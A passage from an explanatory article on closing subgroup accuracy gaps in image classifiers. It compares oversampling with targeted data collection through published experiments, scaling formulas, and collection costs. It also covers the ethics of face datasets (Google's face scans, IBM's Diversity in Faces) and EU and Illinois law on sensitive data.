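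The same method barely worked on UTKFace, a set of more than 20,000 faces. The task was to place each person in one of three age ranges, and the subgroups were four racial categories. The largest gap fell from 39.3 points to 38.5, but the average gap rose from 21.9 to 24.3. Since oversampling needs no new images, it makes sense to try it first and to collect more images if the gap remains.

Bell and Sagun (2022) provide the closest direct comparison of the two repairs in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*. They used FairFace, a set of Flickr face photos with annotators' judgements of age and race, and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch to sort the faces into nine age ranges. They first discarded photos until every racial category had the same number and the same mix of ages. The network still did worst on faces labelled Black.

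Bell and Sagun then tried two fixes. In the first, they put back all the discarded faces from that category, which made it about 1.6 times as large as each of the others. In the second, they kept the balanced set and made each face from that category twice as likely to appear in a batch. Both narrowed the gaps, but adding photographs narrowed them more, even though it increased the category's presence by about 60% while oversampling doubled it.

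Bell and Sagun acknowledge that their result is preliminary, and it covers only one network and one dataset. The extra faces came from the same source as the test faces. Newly collected photographs usually come from a different source, so they may help less.

Waterbirds allows a rougher comparison, because researchers can produce it with any mixture of birds and backgrounds. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) made three versions of the dataset and trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on each in the ordinary way. They tested the networks on normal pictures and on pictures of birds against a plain gray background.

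| Training birds shown on their usual background | Worst-group accuracy, normal pictures | Worst-group accuracy, gray background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced) | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

On the 95% version, Idrissi and colleagues reached 87.6% with cell-balanced sampling, about four points below the balanced set in this table. But their ordinary training reached 85.5%, compared with 73.8% in the table, so the results of the two papers' training recipes differ by more than that four-point gap.

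The last column is more useful for planning a collection because it shows that even the network that never saw a bird on the wrong background had learned to recognise birds almost perfectly. Last-layer retraining relies on this, so an engineer who starts from a pretrained network may need far fewer photographs than full balancing requires.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found a limit to this. They trained a smaller network on pictures whose top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1 and whose bottom half showed a car or a truck. When the digit always matched the vehicle in training, retraining could not recover the difference between cars and trucks well, but it could when the two were mismatched in 1% of the pictures. A few rare pictures in the original training set may therefore determine whether the network learns the right features at all.

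### How error falls as a subgroup grows

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for how a subgroup's error depends on the make-up of the training set:

error of subgroup g ≈ σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training images from the subgroup and n is the number from all subgroups. The other symbols are constants that can differ between subgroups. An engineer estimates them by training on samples of different sizes.

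The first term is the part of the error that only the subgroup's own images reduce. In CIFAR-10S, it would include error that falls as the model learns how a cat looks without colour. The exponent p sets how fast this term shrinks. If p is 0.5, halving the term takes four times as many images. The second term is the part that images from any subgroup reduce, such as error that falls as the model learns the shape of a cat's ears. The last term, δ, is the error that remains however many images the engineer collects. Wrong labels and pictures too blurred to recognise raise it.

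The formula is an assumption, but Rolf and colleagues derived something very close to it in a simple case. Suppose a linear model predicts a number from d features that work the same way for everyone, and each subgroup also has its own constant offset. The expected squared error for subgroup A is then the noise variance multiplied by

1 + 1/n_A + a term of the order of d/n

Only examples from A help estimate A's offset, while all examples help estimate the effect of the features. The minimum is 1.

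#### A worked example

The constants in this example are invented: σ² = 1, τ² = 0.5, p = q = 0.5 and δ = 0.05. The training set is a single class of CIFAR-10S, with 4,750 colour pictures and 250 grayscale ones. The error on grayscale pictures is

1/√250 + 0.5/√5,000 + 0.05 = 0.063 + 0.007 + 0.050 = 12.0%

The table shows the effect of adding grayscale pictures. The second column gives the total number added across all ten rare cells. The last two columns show how much oversampling would still be needed to balance the class, and the resulting effective sample size.

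| Pictures in the rare cell | New pictures for all ten rare cells | Predicted error on the rare cell | Draws of a rare picture per draw of a common one | Effective size of the balanced class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0 | 12.0% | 19 | 950 |
| 500 | 2,500 | 10.2% | 9.5 | 1,810 |
| 1,000 | 7,500 | 8.8% | 4.75 | 3,300 |
| 2,000 | 17,500 | 7.8% | 2.4 | 5,630 |
| 4,750 | 45,000 | 7.0% | 1 | 9,500 |

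The first 250 new grayscale pictures lower the error by 1.9 points, while the last 2,750 lower it by less than 1 point. Stopping at 2,000 per cell gives more than four fifths of the improvement with 17,500 pictures instead of 45,000. Collecting 4,500 more colour pictures instead would lower the grayscale error only from 12.0% to 11.8%.

Oversampling changes neither n_g nor n. However often training repeats the 250 grayscale pictures, n_g stays at 250 and n at 5,000, so the predicted error stays at 12.0%. Oversampling can still lower the real error, because the formula's constants apply to one way of training and change when the training changes. The experiments above suggest that this change is sometimes large and sometimes negligible.

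The formula also does not account for the spurious correlation, because it has no term for the ratio between cells. In CIFAR-10S, new grayscale cats would add information and also lower the 19 to 1 odds, so the true gain could be larger than the table shows. Combining collection with oversampling addresses both the lack of information and the imbalance. An engineer who collects 750 new pictures for each rare cell and then oversamples to balance the cells repeats each rare picture 4.75 times instead of 19 and more than triples the effective sample size.

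#### Exponents from real images

Rolf and colleagues fitted their formula to two image tasks and to three other kinds of data. The first image task, CIFAR-4, uses the planes, cars, birds and horses of CIFAR-10. The network classifies each image by whether its subject moves by air or by land, and the subgroups are animals and vehicles. Each subgroup has equal numbers of both classes, so there is no spurious correlation. The second task is to tell malignant from benign skin lesions in photographs from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, and the subgroups are patients aged 55 or over and younger patients. Both tasks used a ResNet-18 pretrained on other images.

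For CIFAR-4, the exponent p was 0.47 for animals and 0.54 for vehicles, so halving the first term takes about 4.4 times as many animal pictures or 3.6 times as many vehicle pictures. Pictures from the other subgroup had almost no effect.

The exponents for the skin photographs were much smaller, at 0.20 for older patients and 0.13 for younger ones. At those rates, halving the first term takes 32 times as many photographs of older patients, or about 200 times as many of younger ones. The total number of photographs also mattered for younger patients, so photographs of older patients helped them too. Such fits are unstable and the exponents are rough, but the contrast is large enough to conclude that collecting the same amount of new data may greatly improve one task and barely improve another.

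### Weighting against a better mix

Rolf and colleagues then compared the effects of adjusting the training and of changing the allocation, which is the share of the training set that comes from each subgroup. They fixed the total at 10,000 images for CIFAR-4 and 4,092 for the skin lesions and varied the allocation from one extreme to the other. At each allocation, they ran ordinary training, oversampling and group DRO ten times each.

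Every method needed some real images from both subgroups. On CIFAR-4, where animals made up 10% of the population, the overall error rose sharply when animals made up less than a tenth or more than four fifths of the training set. On the skin lesion images, it rose when older patients made up less than a fifth. Within those limits the overall error hardly changed, but each subgroup's error changed considerably. An engineer can therefore often give the weaker subgroup a larger share of the training set without raising the overall error much.

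Oversampling and group DRO helped most when one subgroup was nearly absent, and group DRO helped more than oversampling. Their advantage shrank as the subgroup allocation approached its best value. A well-chosen training set with ordinary training did better than a badly chosen one with either method. On the three non-image datasets, Rolf and colleagues weighted the loss instead, which had little effect on two of them and made predictions worse on the third, a set of book reviews.

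Weights can't fully replace a good allocation, because they don't restore the effective sample size that an uneven one loses. Suppose subgroup g has share t_g of the population and share a_g of the N training images, and the loss within it has variance v_g. The weighted estimate of a model's average loss then has variance

(1/N) × sum over subgroups of t_g² × v_g ÷ a_g

The allocation with the smallest variance gives each subgroup a share proportional to t_g × √v_g, its target share times the standard deviation of its loss. If the target is half of each subgroup and the rare subgroup's loss has twice the standard deviation of the common one's, the best training set draws two thirds of its images from the rare subgroup. This result assumes a fixed model, but training changes the model, so it is a better guide to the direction of the adjustment than to its size.

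### Dividing a fixed budget

If the scaling formula holds with the same exponent p for every subgroup, the allocation that minimises the average error of a population follows from it. An extra image from subgroup g lowers the population's error by an amount proportional to

t_g × σ_g² × a_g^(−(p+1))

At the best allocation this amount is the same for every subgroup, since otherwise the engineer could improve the result by swapping one image for another. Solving for the shares gives

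a_g proportional to (t_g × σ_g²)^(1/(p+1))

Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the population, p = 0.5, and both groups have the same σ². If the training set mirrors the population, an extra minority image is worth three times as much as an extra majority image, because the majority's learning curve has already flattened. The minority's best share of the training set is 18.8%, nearly twice its share of the population. If its σ² is four times the majority's, its best share is 36.8%.

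Under these assumptions, over-representing the minority gives better average performance across the population than matching the population's proportions. This undermines the common defence of skewed datasets, that they serve the population best on average because they reflect it. An engineer who cares most about the worst-performing subgroup would over-represent the minority even more.

However, the formula needs the constants, and raising a minority's share doesn't always help. *How does promoting the minority fraction affect generalization?* (2024), a theoretical study, tested this on 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of animals and airplanes. As the smaller group's share increased, test accuracy rose or fell depending on whether that group was the airplanes or the animals. Each group was also a class, so the result applies more to class balance than to subgroup balance.

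Extra images can also do harm, although the scaling formula implies they cannot. SONIC, one study in the skin-lesion archive, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images. All of its lesions are benign, and coloured dots make its images easy to recognise. On test images from the other studies, a network trained on all the images had an AUC of 0.890, while one trained without SONIC, on 44% fewer images, had an AUC of 0.905. New photographs from a single source can introduce a new spurious correlation, so each source should ideally supply images of every class.

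#### Planning from a pilot sample

An engineer seldom knows the constants in advance. Rolf and colleagues tested whether they could estimate the constants from a small pilot sample, using book reviews instead of images because that was their largest dataset. The task was to predict a reader's rating from 1 to 5, and the subgroups were reviews of history books and reviews of fantasy books.

They took a pilot set of 2,500 reviews of each genre, trained on many smaller subsets of it and fitted the formula to the errors. They then used the formula to find the allocation with the lowest forecast error for the worse genre, and drew fresh training sets with that allocation at one, two, four and eight times the size of the pilot. They repeated the procedure ten times.

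At all four sizes, the pilot-based allocation gave a lower worst-genre error, on average, than either equal numbers or the genres' natural proportions, without raising the overall error. The best allocation in hindsight had only 1% to 7% history reviews, so balancing the genres would have used about half of the budget on reviews that did little for the worse genre. The recommended share varied widely between pilots when the new set was eight times as large, which is a reason to collect in stages. It is unclear whether the method works as well on photographs, because the test used word counts and a simple linear classifier.

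### Whose photographs help

The scaling formula treats all images from outside a subgroup alike. Face recognition provides a direct test of this simplification and of the usual advice to collect images of underrepresented groups. In *Evaluation of targeted dataset collection on racial equity in face recognition*, Hong, Kohno and Morgenstern (2023) considered a hypothetical company that trains a system, learns that it works badly for one racial group and can add a fixed number of photographs.

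The task was to decide whether two photographs show the same person. Hong and colleagues measured performance by AUC, here the chance that a pair showing the same person gets a higher similarity score than a pair showing different people. They used three datasets, each with four racial categories, and three kinds of network.

| Dataset | People per category | Photographs per person |
|---|---|---|
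| BFW | 180 | 25 |
| VMER | 400 | 108 |
| BUPT | 5,000 | 18 |

Each experiment started with photographs from one category. At each step, the researchers added people from a single category, either the same one or a new one, and retrained from scratch, so only the photographs changed.

Adding photographs of people from any category improved the AUC for every category, including the original one, in all three datasets and with all three networks. But which category's photographs helped most depended on the dataset.

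On VMER, the standard advice worked, as each category improved most when the researchers added people from that category, whether or not the initial set already included it. This advantage shrank as the initial set grew, as one would expect if the first term of the scaling formula had begun to flatten.

On BUPT, photographs of people labelled African or Caucasian helped every test group, including the Asian and Indian groups, more than photographs of people labelled Asian or Indian did. Faces fill more of the frame in BUPT's Asian and Indian training photographs than in the test photographs, which might have explained the pattern. But it remained when Hong and colleagues controlled for this difference, and they could not identify the cause. An engineer who relied only on the VMER result would have collected the wrong photographs for BUPT.

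When the researchers added people from the category with the lowest initial AUC, that category always improved significantly more than when they added anyone else. This is compatible with the BUPT result, because a category can be absent from the training set without being the one on which the network performs worst. It is therefore better to choose whom to photograph mainly by measured performance, and only secondarily by who is missing.

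Adding images of the group that already has the best results can widen the gaps between groups. On BUPT, adding African photographs narrowed the largest difference between categories because the African category had started lowest. Adding Caucasian photographs widened it because that category had started highest and improved further. This happened even when the initial training set contained no Caucasian faces, so adding photographs of a missing group can improve results for every group while making them less equal.

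The experiments simplify the usual situation, in which a group is scarce rather than entirely absent. The racial labels are also imperfect. BUPT's labels come partly from nationality and partly from an automatic classifier, and the three datasets define their categories differently.

### Two audits of commercial face analysis

The best-known case of targeted collection began with *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classify a person's gender from a photograph. The programs had much higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for any other group. Standard face datasets of the time contained very few people with darker skin.

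The companies responded quickly. *Actionable Auditing*, a 2019 follow-up audit by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, examined the effect of publicly naming companies. According to Hong and colleagues, the updated programs made far fewer mistakes on people with darker skin, which the companies attributed to new, more diverse training photographs. Microsoft, for example, said it had collected more data across skin tones, genders and ages. Rolf and colleagues add that overall accuracy often rose as well.

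This is good evidence that large gaps in a commercial product can close within about a year, but weaker evidence that the photographs closed them. An outside audit tests only the finished product, so it can't separate the effect of new photographs from that of other changes the company may have made to the network, training method, labels or decision threshold. Companies that know how an auditor will test them also have a reason to concentrate on that test. Hong and colleagues' experiments make the companies' explanation plausible, since new photographs alone raised performance, but academic datasets are far smaller than commercial ones, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

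### A procedure for collecting

The experiments above suggest collecting in rounds, with a measurement before and after each.

1. **Set aside the test pictures.** Choose them before collecting any training pictures, take them from the setting in which the classifier will work, and include enough from every cell to detect the improvement that matters.
2. **Take a pilot.** If a subgroup has too few pictures to train on subsets of different sizes, collect a small batch first, from several sources and in every class.
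3. **Draw a learning curve for each subgroup.** Train on, say, a quarter, a half and all of the subgroup's pictures while leaving the others unchanged. Use several random subsets of each size. Rolf and colleagues also kept the number of optimiser steps roughly constant, so that a smaller set didn't mean shorter training.
4. **Rehearse the alternatives.** Hold back some pictures from each subgroup and add them one subgroup at a time, as Hong and colleagues did, to see whose pictures help the worst-served subgroup most.
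5. **Collect a batch.** By default, take it from the subgroup with the highest error, unless the rehearsal clearly favours another.
6. **Retrain and retest.** Train on the enlarged set with and without oversampling, and train on the old set with oversampling as a control. Compare all of them in every cell.

The learning curve can give a rough forecast without curve-fitting software. With the invented constants from the worked example, the grayscale error is 18.3% at 63 pictures, 14.7% at 125 and 12.0% at 250. The first doubling lowers the error by 3.7 points and the second by 2.6, so each drop is about 0.72 times the one before. The next doubling should then lower it by about 1.9 points, to 10.1%, and the formula gives 10.2%. If the drops keep shrinking at this rate, the error will fall about 6.7 points below 12.0% in total, to a floor near 5%.

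Real curves are noisier. With 1,000 test pictures from the subgroup, a measured error of 12% has a margin of about ±2 points, nearly as large as the drop between neighbouring points on the curve. Testing all the networks on the same pictures and averaging several runs both reduce the noise. Even then, the forecast is more reliable for the next doubling than for the third.

The control in step 6 matters because a new batch changes both the information in the training set and its balance. If oversampling the old pictures works as well as adding new ones, the engineer can save the cost of the next round. If the new pictures work better, the difference is the improvement gained by paying for them.

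Adaptive collection repeats the loop, taking each round's batch from whichever subgroup is then doing worst. Hong and colleagues cite theoretical work by Jacob Abernethy and colleagues showing that this rule converges on a model that minimizes the worst subgroup's loss. Bell and Sagun's FairFace result is consistent with this approach, since the category with the worst performance was already as large as the others and still benefited from being made larger.

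The rule has no natural stopping point, because subgroups can have different floors. If the rare cell in the worked example had a floor of 8% instead of 5%, its error at 4,750 pictures per cell would be 10.0%, against 7.0% for the common cell, and an engineer following the rule would collect more rare pictures. Another 15,250 would lower the error only to 9.0%, and the engineer would have to collect still more. An engineer should therefore stop when the gain forecast from the learning curve is too small to justify the next batch, or when two rounds in a row have brought no improvement larger than the margin of error. If a large gap remains at that point, the cause is probably something other than the number of pictures.

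## What targeted collection costs

Every round of collection takes money and staff time and reduces the privacy of the people in the pictures. Few projects publish their costs. Two that do are GeoDE, a set of photographs of everyday objects around the world, and FHIBE, a set of photographs of people who gave their consent. Excluding researchers' time, an image in FHIBE cost almost 70 times as much as one in GeoDE.

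### GeoDE: photographs of objects

Large image sets gathered from the web come mostly from North America and Western Europe, and models trained on them do worse on ordinary objects from other regions. To help fill this gap, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) built *GeoDE* by paying people to photograph 40 kinds of object, such as stoves, fences and religious buildings, in six world regions. They hired the photographers through Appen, which recruits online workers. For each task, a worker could submit up to three new photographs, each showing a different object of the same kind. The object had to fill at least a quarter of the frame, and Appen's staff checked every image by hand.

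More than 4,500 workers supplied 61,940 images, about 258 for each combination of object and region. Each image cost $1.08, including pay and checking but not researchers' time, for a total of about $67,000. At that price, the 45,000 images needed to balance CIFAR-10S would cost $48,600, and the 17,500 that brought most of the benefit in the worked example would cost $18,900.

Cost limited the size of the dataset, and the location of Appen's workers limited its coverage. Most images from each region come from three or four countries, which the researchers chose partly because Appen already had people there. The African images come mainly from Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa. Workers also sent too few images of stoves until the researchers reworded the request to define a stove as any electric, gas or induction cooking surface.

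The price per image can also mislead, because a training image helps less when the model is tested on pictures from a different source. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 250 images from Dollar Street, an older set of household photographs, and tested it on the rest of that set. Matching its accuracy took 3,000 GeoDE images, or twelve for each Dollar Street image, so the effective price of replacing one Dollar Street image on that test was about $13. When the test images came from GeoDE, training on all 4,788 Dollar Street images of the same objects gave lower accuracy than training on 250 GeoDE images. Such mismatches between sources are another reason to start with a pilot batch.

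### FHIBE: photographs of people

Photographs of people require consent, which must still be honoured after publication. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, describe how Sony AI handled consent for FHIBE, a set for testing programs that detect, outline or recognise people. It has 10,318 images of 1,981 adults from 81 countries and areas. Participants submitted photos of themselves, signed a consent form and reported their own age, ancestry, pronouns and skin tone. They earned at least the local minimum wage for their time, and the median payment was 12 times that.

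Sony collected 28,703 images and kept 36% of them. According to *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), the others were dropped mainly because they lacked valid consent, showed logos or copyrighted material, or came from groups that already had enough images. The first two amounts in this table are Sony's approximate figures, and the others are calculated from them.

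| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 28,703 images from three data companies | $308,500 |
| Quality checks, legal services and the data platform | $450,000 |
| Collection cost per image collected | $10.75 |
| Collection cost per image kept | $29.90 |
| Total cost per image kept | $73.50 |
| Total cost per person shown | $383 |

These costs don't include the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked at least part-time on the project during its two to three years. A larger set would spread the fixed costs over more photographs, but 45,000 photographs of people at $29.90 each, plus the same fixed costs, would still come to about $1.8 million. That estimate is probably too high for an ordinary training set, because FHIBE also has detailed outlines of bodies and faces, which a classifier doesn't need.

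Sony's spending did not produce the planned balance. The company had asked for roughly equal numbers in 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry, but 44.7% of the images in the finished set come from Africa, 40.6% from Asia and Oceania, and 4.4% from Europe. The set also has too few older people and people with lighter skin. Dividing the images by age group, pronoun, detailed ancestry and skin tone gives 1,234 groups, with a median of nine images each.

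Recruitment rules narrowed the set further. All the project materials were in English, so participants had to pass a short English test, and Sony excluded residents of mainland China and of four US states. The pictures are also less varied than web images, since people tend to stand close to the camera and in the middle of the frame. Many models scored better on FHIBE than on web images, so the dataset may understate their errors in real use.

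Sony's terms forbid using FHIBE images to train models, except for tools that detect or reduce bias. Engineers can use the dataset to measure performance gaps between subgroups, but generally can't add its images to a training set to close them.

### How the price rises with rarity

Recruiting a rare subgroup means paying to find its members as well as to photograph them. If a subgroup makes up a share s of the people a recruiter reaches, the recruiter has to screen 1/s people on average for each one found:

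cost per person found = (cost of screening one person ÷ s) + cost of photographing one person

The table uses invented prices of $1 for screening and $10 for photographing.

| Share of the people reached | People screened per person found | Cost per person found |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | $12 |
| 20% | 5 | $15 |
| 5% | 20 | $30 |
| 1% | 100 | $110 |
| 0.25% | 400 | $410 |

The last row applies when an engineer needs a combination of two independent attributes, each at 5%, which gives a joint share of 0.25%. Most of the cost is for photographs when the group is common and for searching when it is rare.

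Finding 200 people from a 5% subgroup takes 4,000 screenings on average, but a recruiter who wants to be about 95% sure of finding them should plan for about 4,450. Testing the model on the subgroup with a margin of error of ±2 points at 90% accuracy takes about 1,000 more pictures, which means another 20,000 screenings if each shows a different person.

Recruiting people where the subgroup is common costs less. GeoDE used this approach, requesting pictures region by region. But photographs taken in only a few places share lighting, cameras and backgrounds, which creates the same risk as with the skin photographs that all came from one study.

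Screening also intrudes on people's privacy. To find one member of a group that makes up 5% of the population, a recruiter has to ask an average of 20 people about their race, age or disability, and 19 of them disclose it without being selected.

### What oversampling costs instead

Repeating images already in the training set takes, at most, extra computing time. On CIFAR-10S, it adds time only when epochs are lengthened to 95,000 draws, 1.9 times the ordinary length. If an ordinary run takes an hour on a graphics card that rents for $2 an hour, the longer epochs add $1.80. Even a search like that of Idrissi and colleagues, with 50 settings and five runs of each, would cost $950, about a fiftieth of the price of 45,000 images at GeoDE's rate.

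Oversampling by cell needs an attribute label on every training image, and labelling can cost far more than the computing. At a hypothetical price of five cents per judgement, with three people judging each image, labelling the 162,770 training images in CelebA would cost about $24,400. Labelling only its validation set, about 20,000 images, would cost about $3,000, which is another reason to label that set first.

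### Who assigns the attribute

A label for race, sex or skin tone can come from the person shown, from someone looking at the picture, or from software. Among the face datasets Hong and colleagues used, BFW was sorted by software, while VMER was labeled by human annotators because its makers distrusted the software on diverse faces. Hong and colleagues also cite Khan and Fu, who found that the racial categories in face datasets leave out minority ethnic groups.

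Self-report avoids guessing, which Xiang and colleagues argue can entrench stereotypes and harm people whom annotators misjudge. But nobody can confirm a stated ancestry from a photograph, so Sony accepted participants' answers and checked them only for systematic errors. Participants could also decline some questions. Self-report is rarely possible for images gathered from the web because nobody knows who the people in them are.

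The label should also match the attribute that could be misleading the classifier. Sony asked for ancestry and skin tone separately, and Xiang and colleagues found much larger gaps between groups when they divided people by both than by either alone. Skin tone is therefore a poor substitute for ancestry, although many audits use it as one.

Labelling errors do the most damage to rare subgroups. Suppose 5% of the images in a class are grayscale, and a labeller mislabels 5% of the grayscale images and 5% of the colour ones. Out of 5,000 images, the labeller correctly marks 237.5 of the 250 grayscale images on average, but also marks 237.5 of the 4,750 colour images as grayscale. Half of the images labelled grayscale are therefore in colour.

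Balancing with these labels still helps. About a quarter of the draws would be grayscale instead of half, but that would cut the prior odds in CIFAR-10S from 19:1 to about 3:1. This fits Alloula and colleagues' finding that moderate labelling errors did little harm to rebalancing.

Labelling errors do more harm to measurement. Suppose half the images labelled grayscale are actually colour. A classifier that is 90% accurate on colour images and 60% on grayscale ones would then be about 75% accurate on the images labelled grayscale. The engineer would see a gap of 15 points when the true gap is 30. This assumes that the labelling errors are random, and software errors often aren't. The commercial programs in the *Gender Shades* audit misjudged gender most often for darker-skinned women, so an engineer who used such a program to label sex would mislabel many of the people the new data was meant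 to help.

### Google's face scans

In 2019 the New York Daily News reported that contractors for Google had been collecting face scans, particularly from people with darker skin, for the Pixel 4 phone. 11Alive's *Atlanta demands Google explain 'profoundly alarming' report* (2019) summarised allegations that the contractors had sought out homeless Black people in Atlanta, attracted them with gift cards and not fully explained what the scans were for. The city asked Google to respond.

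Google replied that the work was for the phone's face-unlock feature and that it had suspended the programme, according to The Next Web's *Google exploited homeless black people to develop the Pixel 4's facial recognition* (2019). Google had engaged the contractors as temporary workers through the staffing company Randstad. The following month, Google admitted that the project had violated its internal policy and promised changes, according to The Star's *Google admits 'dark skin' face scan project violated internal policy* (2019). Several people who worked on the project had told the Daily News that one or more of its leaders pushed them to use predatory tactics.

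Much of the evidence comes from the contractors' own accounts, but Google's admission makes it hard to dismiss as rumour. A phone's failure to recognise dark-skinned owners is a real fault, and collecting new pictures was a reasonable way to fix it. The harm came from how the contractors recruited. Recruiters who must fill a quota for a rare group by a deadline, with only a small payment to offer, tend to choose whoever is easiest to persuade, often people who badly need the money. Sony's rules for FHIBE guard against this by barring coercive recruitment, setting minimum pay and excluding adults who might be unable to protect themselves from abuse.

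### IBM's Diversity in Faces

IBM avoided recruiting people for its Diversity in Faces dataset, released in January 2019, by using about a million photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The paper *Diversity in Faces* (2019) lists the measurements that came with each face, including distances between facial features, skin colour, and predicted age and gender. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that software produced most of these labels and that human workers also estimated age and gender.

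IBM's purpose in creating the dataset was to reduce bias. In a sworn statement, IBM researcher Michele Merler described an industry-wide problem with recognising people who were not light-skinned men. Merler stated that the measurements were meant to help other researchers judge how diverse their own datasets were, and that IBM never intended them to identify anyone. IBM gave the dataset away free for non-commercial research. This account comes from the court order in *Vance v. Microsoft* (2022), from the US District Court for the Western District of Washington.

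Many of the photographers and the people they had photographed didn't know that IBM was using the pictures. The pictures carried Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse them, but IBM had no express consent from photographers or subjects, as Fortune's *Millions of Flickr Photos Were Scraped to Train Facial Recognition Software* (2019) pointed out. A photographer's licence also doesn't mean that the person in the picture consented. Tim Janecyk, one of the people who later sued, had photographed strangers on the streets of Chicago and didn't know most of their names, so nobody could have asked them for consent afterwards.

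IBM defended the project as research to make face recognition more accurate and offered to remove pictures on request, according to Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019). CBS News reported on a Flickr user who found her photographs in the set and learned she could request their removal only by email.

Removing an image from IBM's copy would not have removed it from every other copy. Two people working for Microsoft downloaded the set in February 2019. One was a contractor who needed test images to compare face-recognition products, including one Microsoft was considering buying, and the other was a research intern. Both found the images unsuitable, but Microsoft later could not establish where the contractor had stored the files. Sony's plan for FHIBE is stricter. Sony records everyone who downloads the set, and when a participant withdraws, it issues a new version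 and tells those users to delete the old one. Even so, Sony warns participants that withdrawal can't undo anything others have already built from their data.

Janecyk and another Illinois resident, Steven Vance, sued several companies in 2020 under the state's biometric privacy law. In *Vance v. International Business Machines Corporation*, they sought $5,000 per violation for an estimated class of more than 10,000 people. At one violation per person, damages would total at least $50 million, or more than $50 for each image in the set, which IBM had gathered at almost no cost.

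No court ordered such a payment. In 2020, a federal judge let most of the claims against IBM go ahead, as Biometric Update's *Six of eight claims in IBM biometric data privacy suit upheld* reported, and the two sides later agreed to end the case. Microsoft and Amazon won their cases, according to Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies*. The same article lists Google as a winner, but MediaPost's *Google Must Face Privacy Suit Over Alleged Faceprint Database* describes a ruling that allowed the claims to continue. The two articles may refer to different stages of the case.

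### Whether better recognition helps the people recognised

Some critics would object to these projects even if every participant had consented and been paid well, because their concern is what the finished system does. Malkia Devich Cyril, founder of the racial justice organisation MediaJustice, argued that accuracy should not be the goal for such an invasive technology, in comments quoted by Stanford CIS's *Google reportedly targeted people with 'dark skin' to improve facial recognition*. Cyril said that where policing is already biased, nobody should want to make the technology easier to use against Black people, Muslims or undocumented immigrants. In Stanford CIS's *Facial recognition's 'dirty little secret'*, the law professor Woody Hartzog called the technology harmful when inaccurate and "incredibly oppressive the more accurate it gets."

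One reply is that inaccurate face recognition does not protect Black people. Police and companies already use the technology, and when a system confuses Black faces, its false matches can lead to the wrong person being questioned or arrested. Hong and colleagues doubt that face recognition will disappear, and argue that its opponents, as much as its developers, need to know how training data affects its errors. They accept that targeted collection can intrude on marginalised groups and expose them to unfair monitoring, and advise developers to weigh those harms before collecting data.

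The disagreement depends partly on whether poor accuracy holds back deployment. If a police force would refuse to buy a system that fails on a third of the population, fixing the failure removes an obstacle to surveillance. If the force would buy it anyway, the fix reduces false matches without changing the amount of surveillance. The benefit also depends on the use. Someone unlocking a phone or having a mole checked for cancer benefits directly from an accurate system, but someone whose face is compared with a watch list may not.

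This objection also applies to oversampling, which has the same aim of making the system more accurate on the group. But oversampling avoids the extra intrusion of collecting more faces. Xiang and colleagues found that three face-matching models were less accurate for people who use "she" and "her", and traced the gap to greater variety in hairstyles. They suggest that a developer could make the model less sensitive to hair instead of photographing more women. FHIBE's terms also forbid using it to evaluate law enforcement tools, though Sony can enforce that only by contract.

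### The law in December 2026

#### European Union

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act covers the data behind "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants. Article 10(3) requires training, validation and test sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as free of errors and complete as possible for their purpose. Their statistical properties must also suit the people on whom the system will be used. The Article does not require equal numbers in each subgroup. Article 10(2) requires providers, the companies that develop the systems, to look for harmful biases and take measures against them.

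Checking for bias often requires data that EU privacy law restricts, including racial or ethnic origin, health, and biometric data that identifies someone. This restriction does not cover sex or age. Article 10 of the EU AI Act used to contain an exception for bias work on high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that exception to a new Article 4a and left Article 10's paragraph on representative data unchanged.

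Under Article 4a, a provider may process sensitive data only when this is strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, and only if it

- could not do the job with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data;
- limits reuse and protects the data with measures such as pseudonyms and controlled access;
- lets no other party receive or access the data;
- deletes it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
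- records why it needed the data.

The main change is that the exception now also covers providers of other AI systems and models, and deployers, the organisations that use a system. It does not require them to look for bias, and they may use it only for bias that is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination.

These conditions affect both oversampling and targeted collection. An engineer who oversamples by race needs the race labels during training, but must delete them afterwards and may have to obtain them again before retraining. The ban on access by others also seems to make it hard to use an outside labelling company. Explicit consent is a separate legal route, and Sony designed its consent forms for FHIBE to meet EU privacy law.

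The European Disability Forum's *EDF Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026) objected that the proposal to widen the exception made sensitive data easier to process instead of placing stronger duties on developers. It considered this especially dangerous for groups that already face discrimination. The regulation justifies the exception on the grounds that correcting bias protects those same groups. Its safeguards are strict as written, but several depend on companies' own judgment of what is necessary.

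The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It postponed the duties for many high-risk systems, including Article 10's requirement for representative data, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Systems built into regulated products have until August 2028. Providers can already use Article 4a to prepare for the Article 10 requirement. Models that exist solely for scientific research fall outside the Act (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

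#### Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 applies to private organisations that collect biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of face geometry. Before collecting any, they must tell the person in writing what they are collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. They must also publish a schedule for destroying the data. They may not sell the data or otherwise profit from it, even with a signed release.

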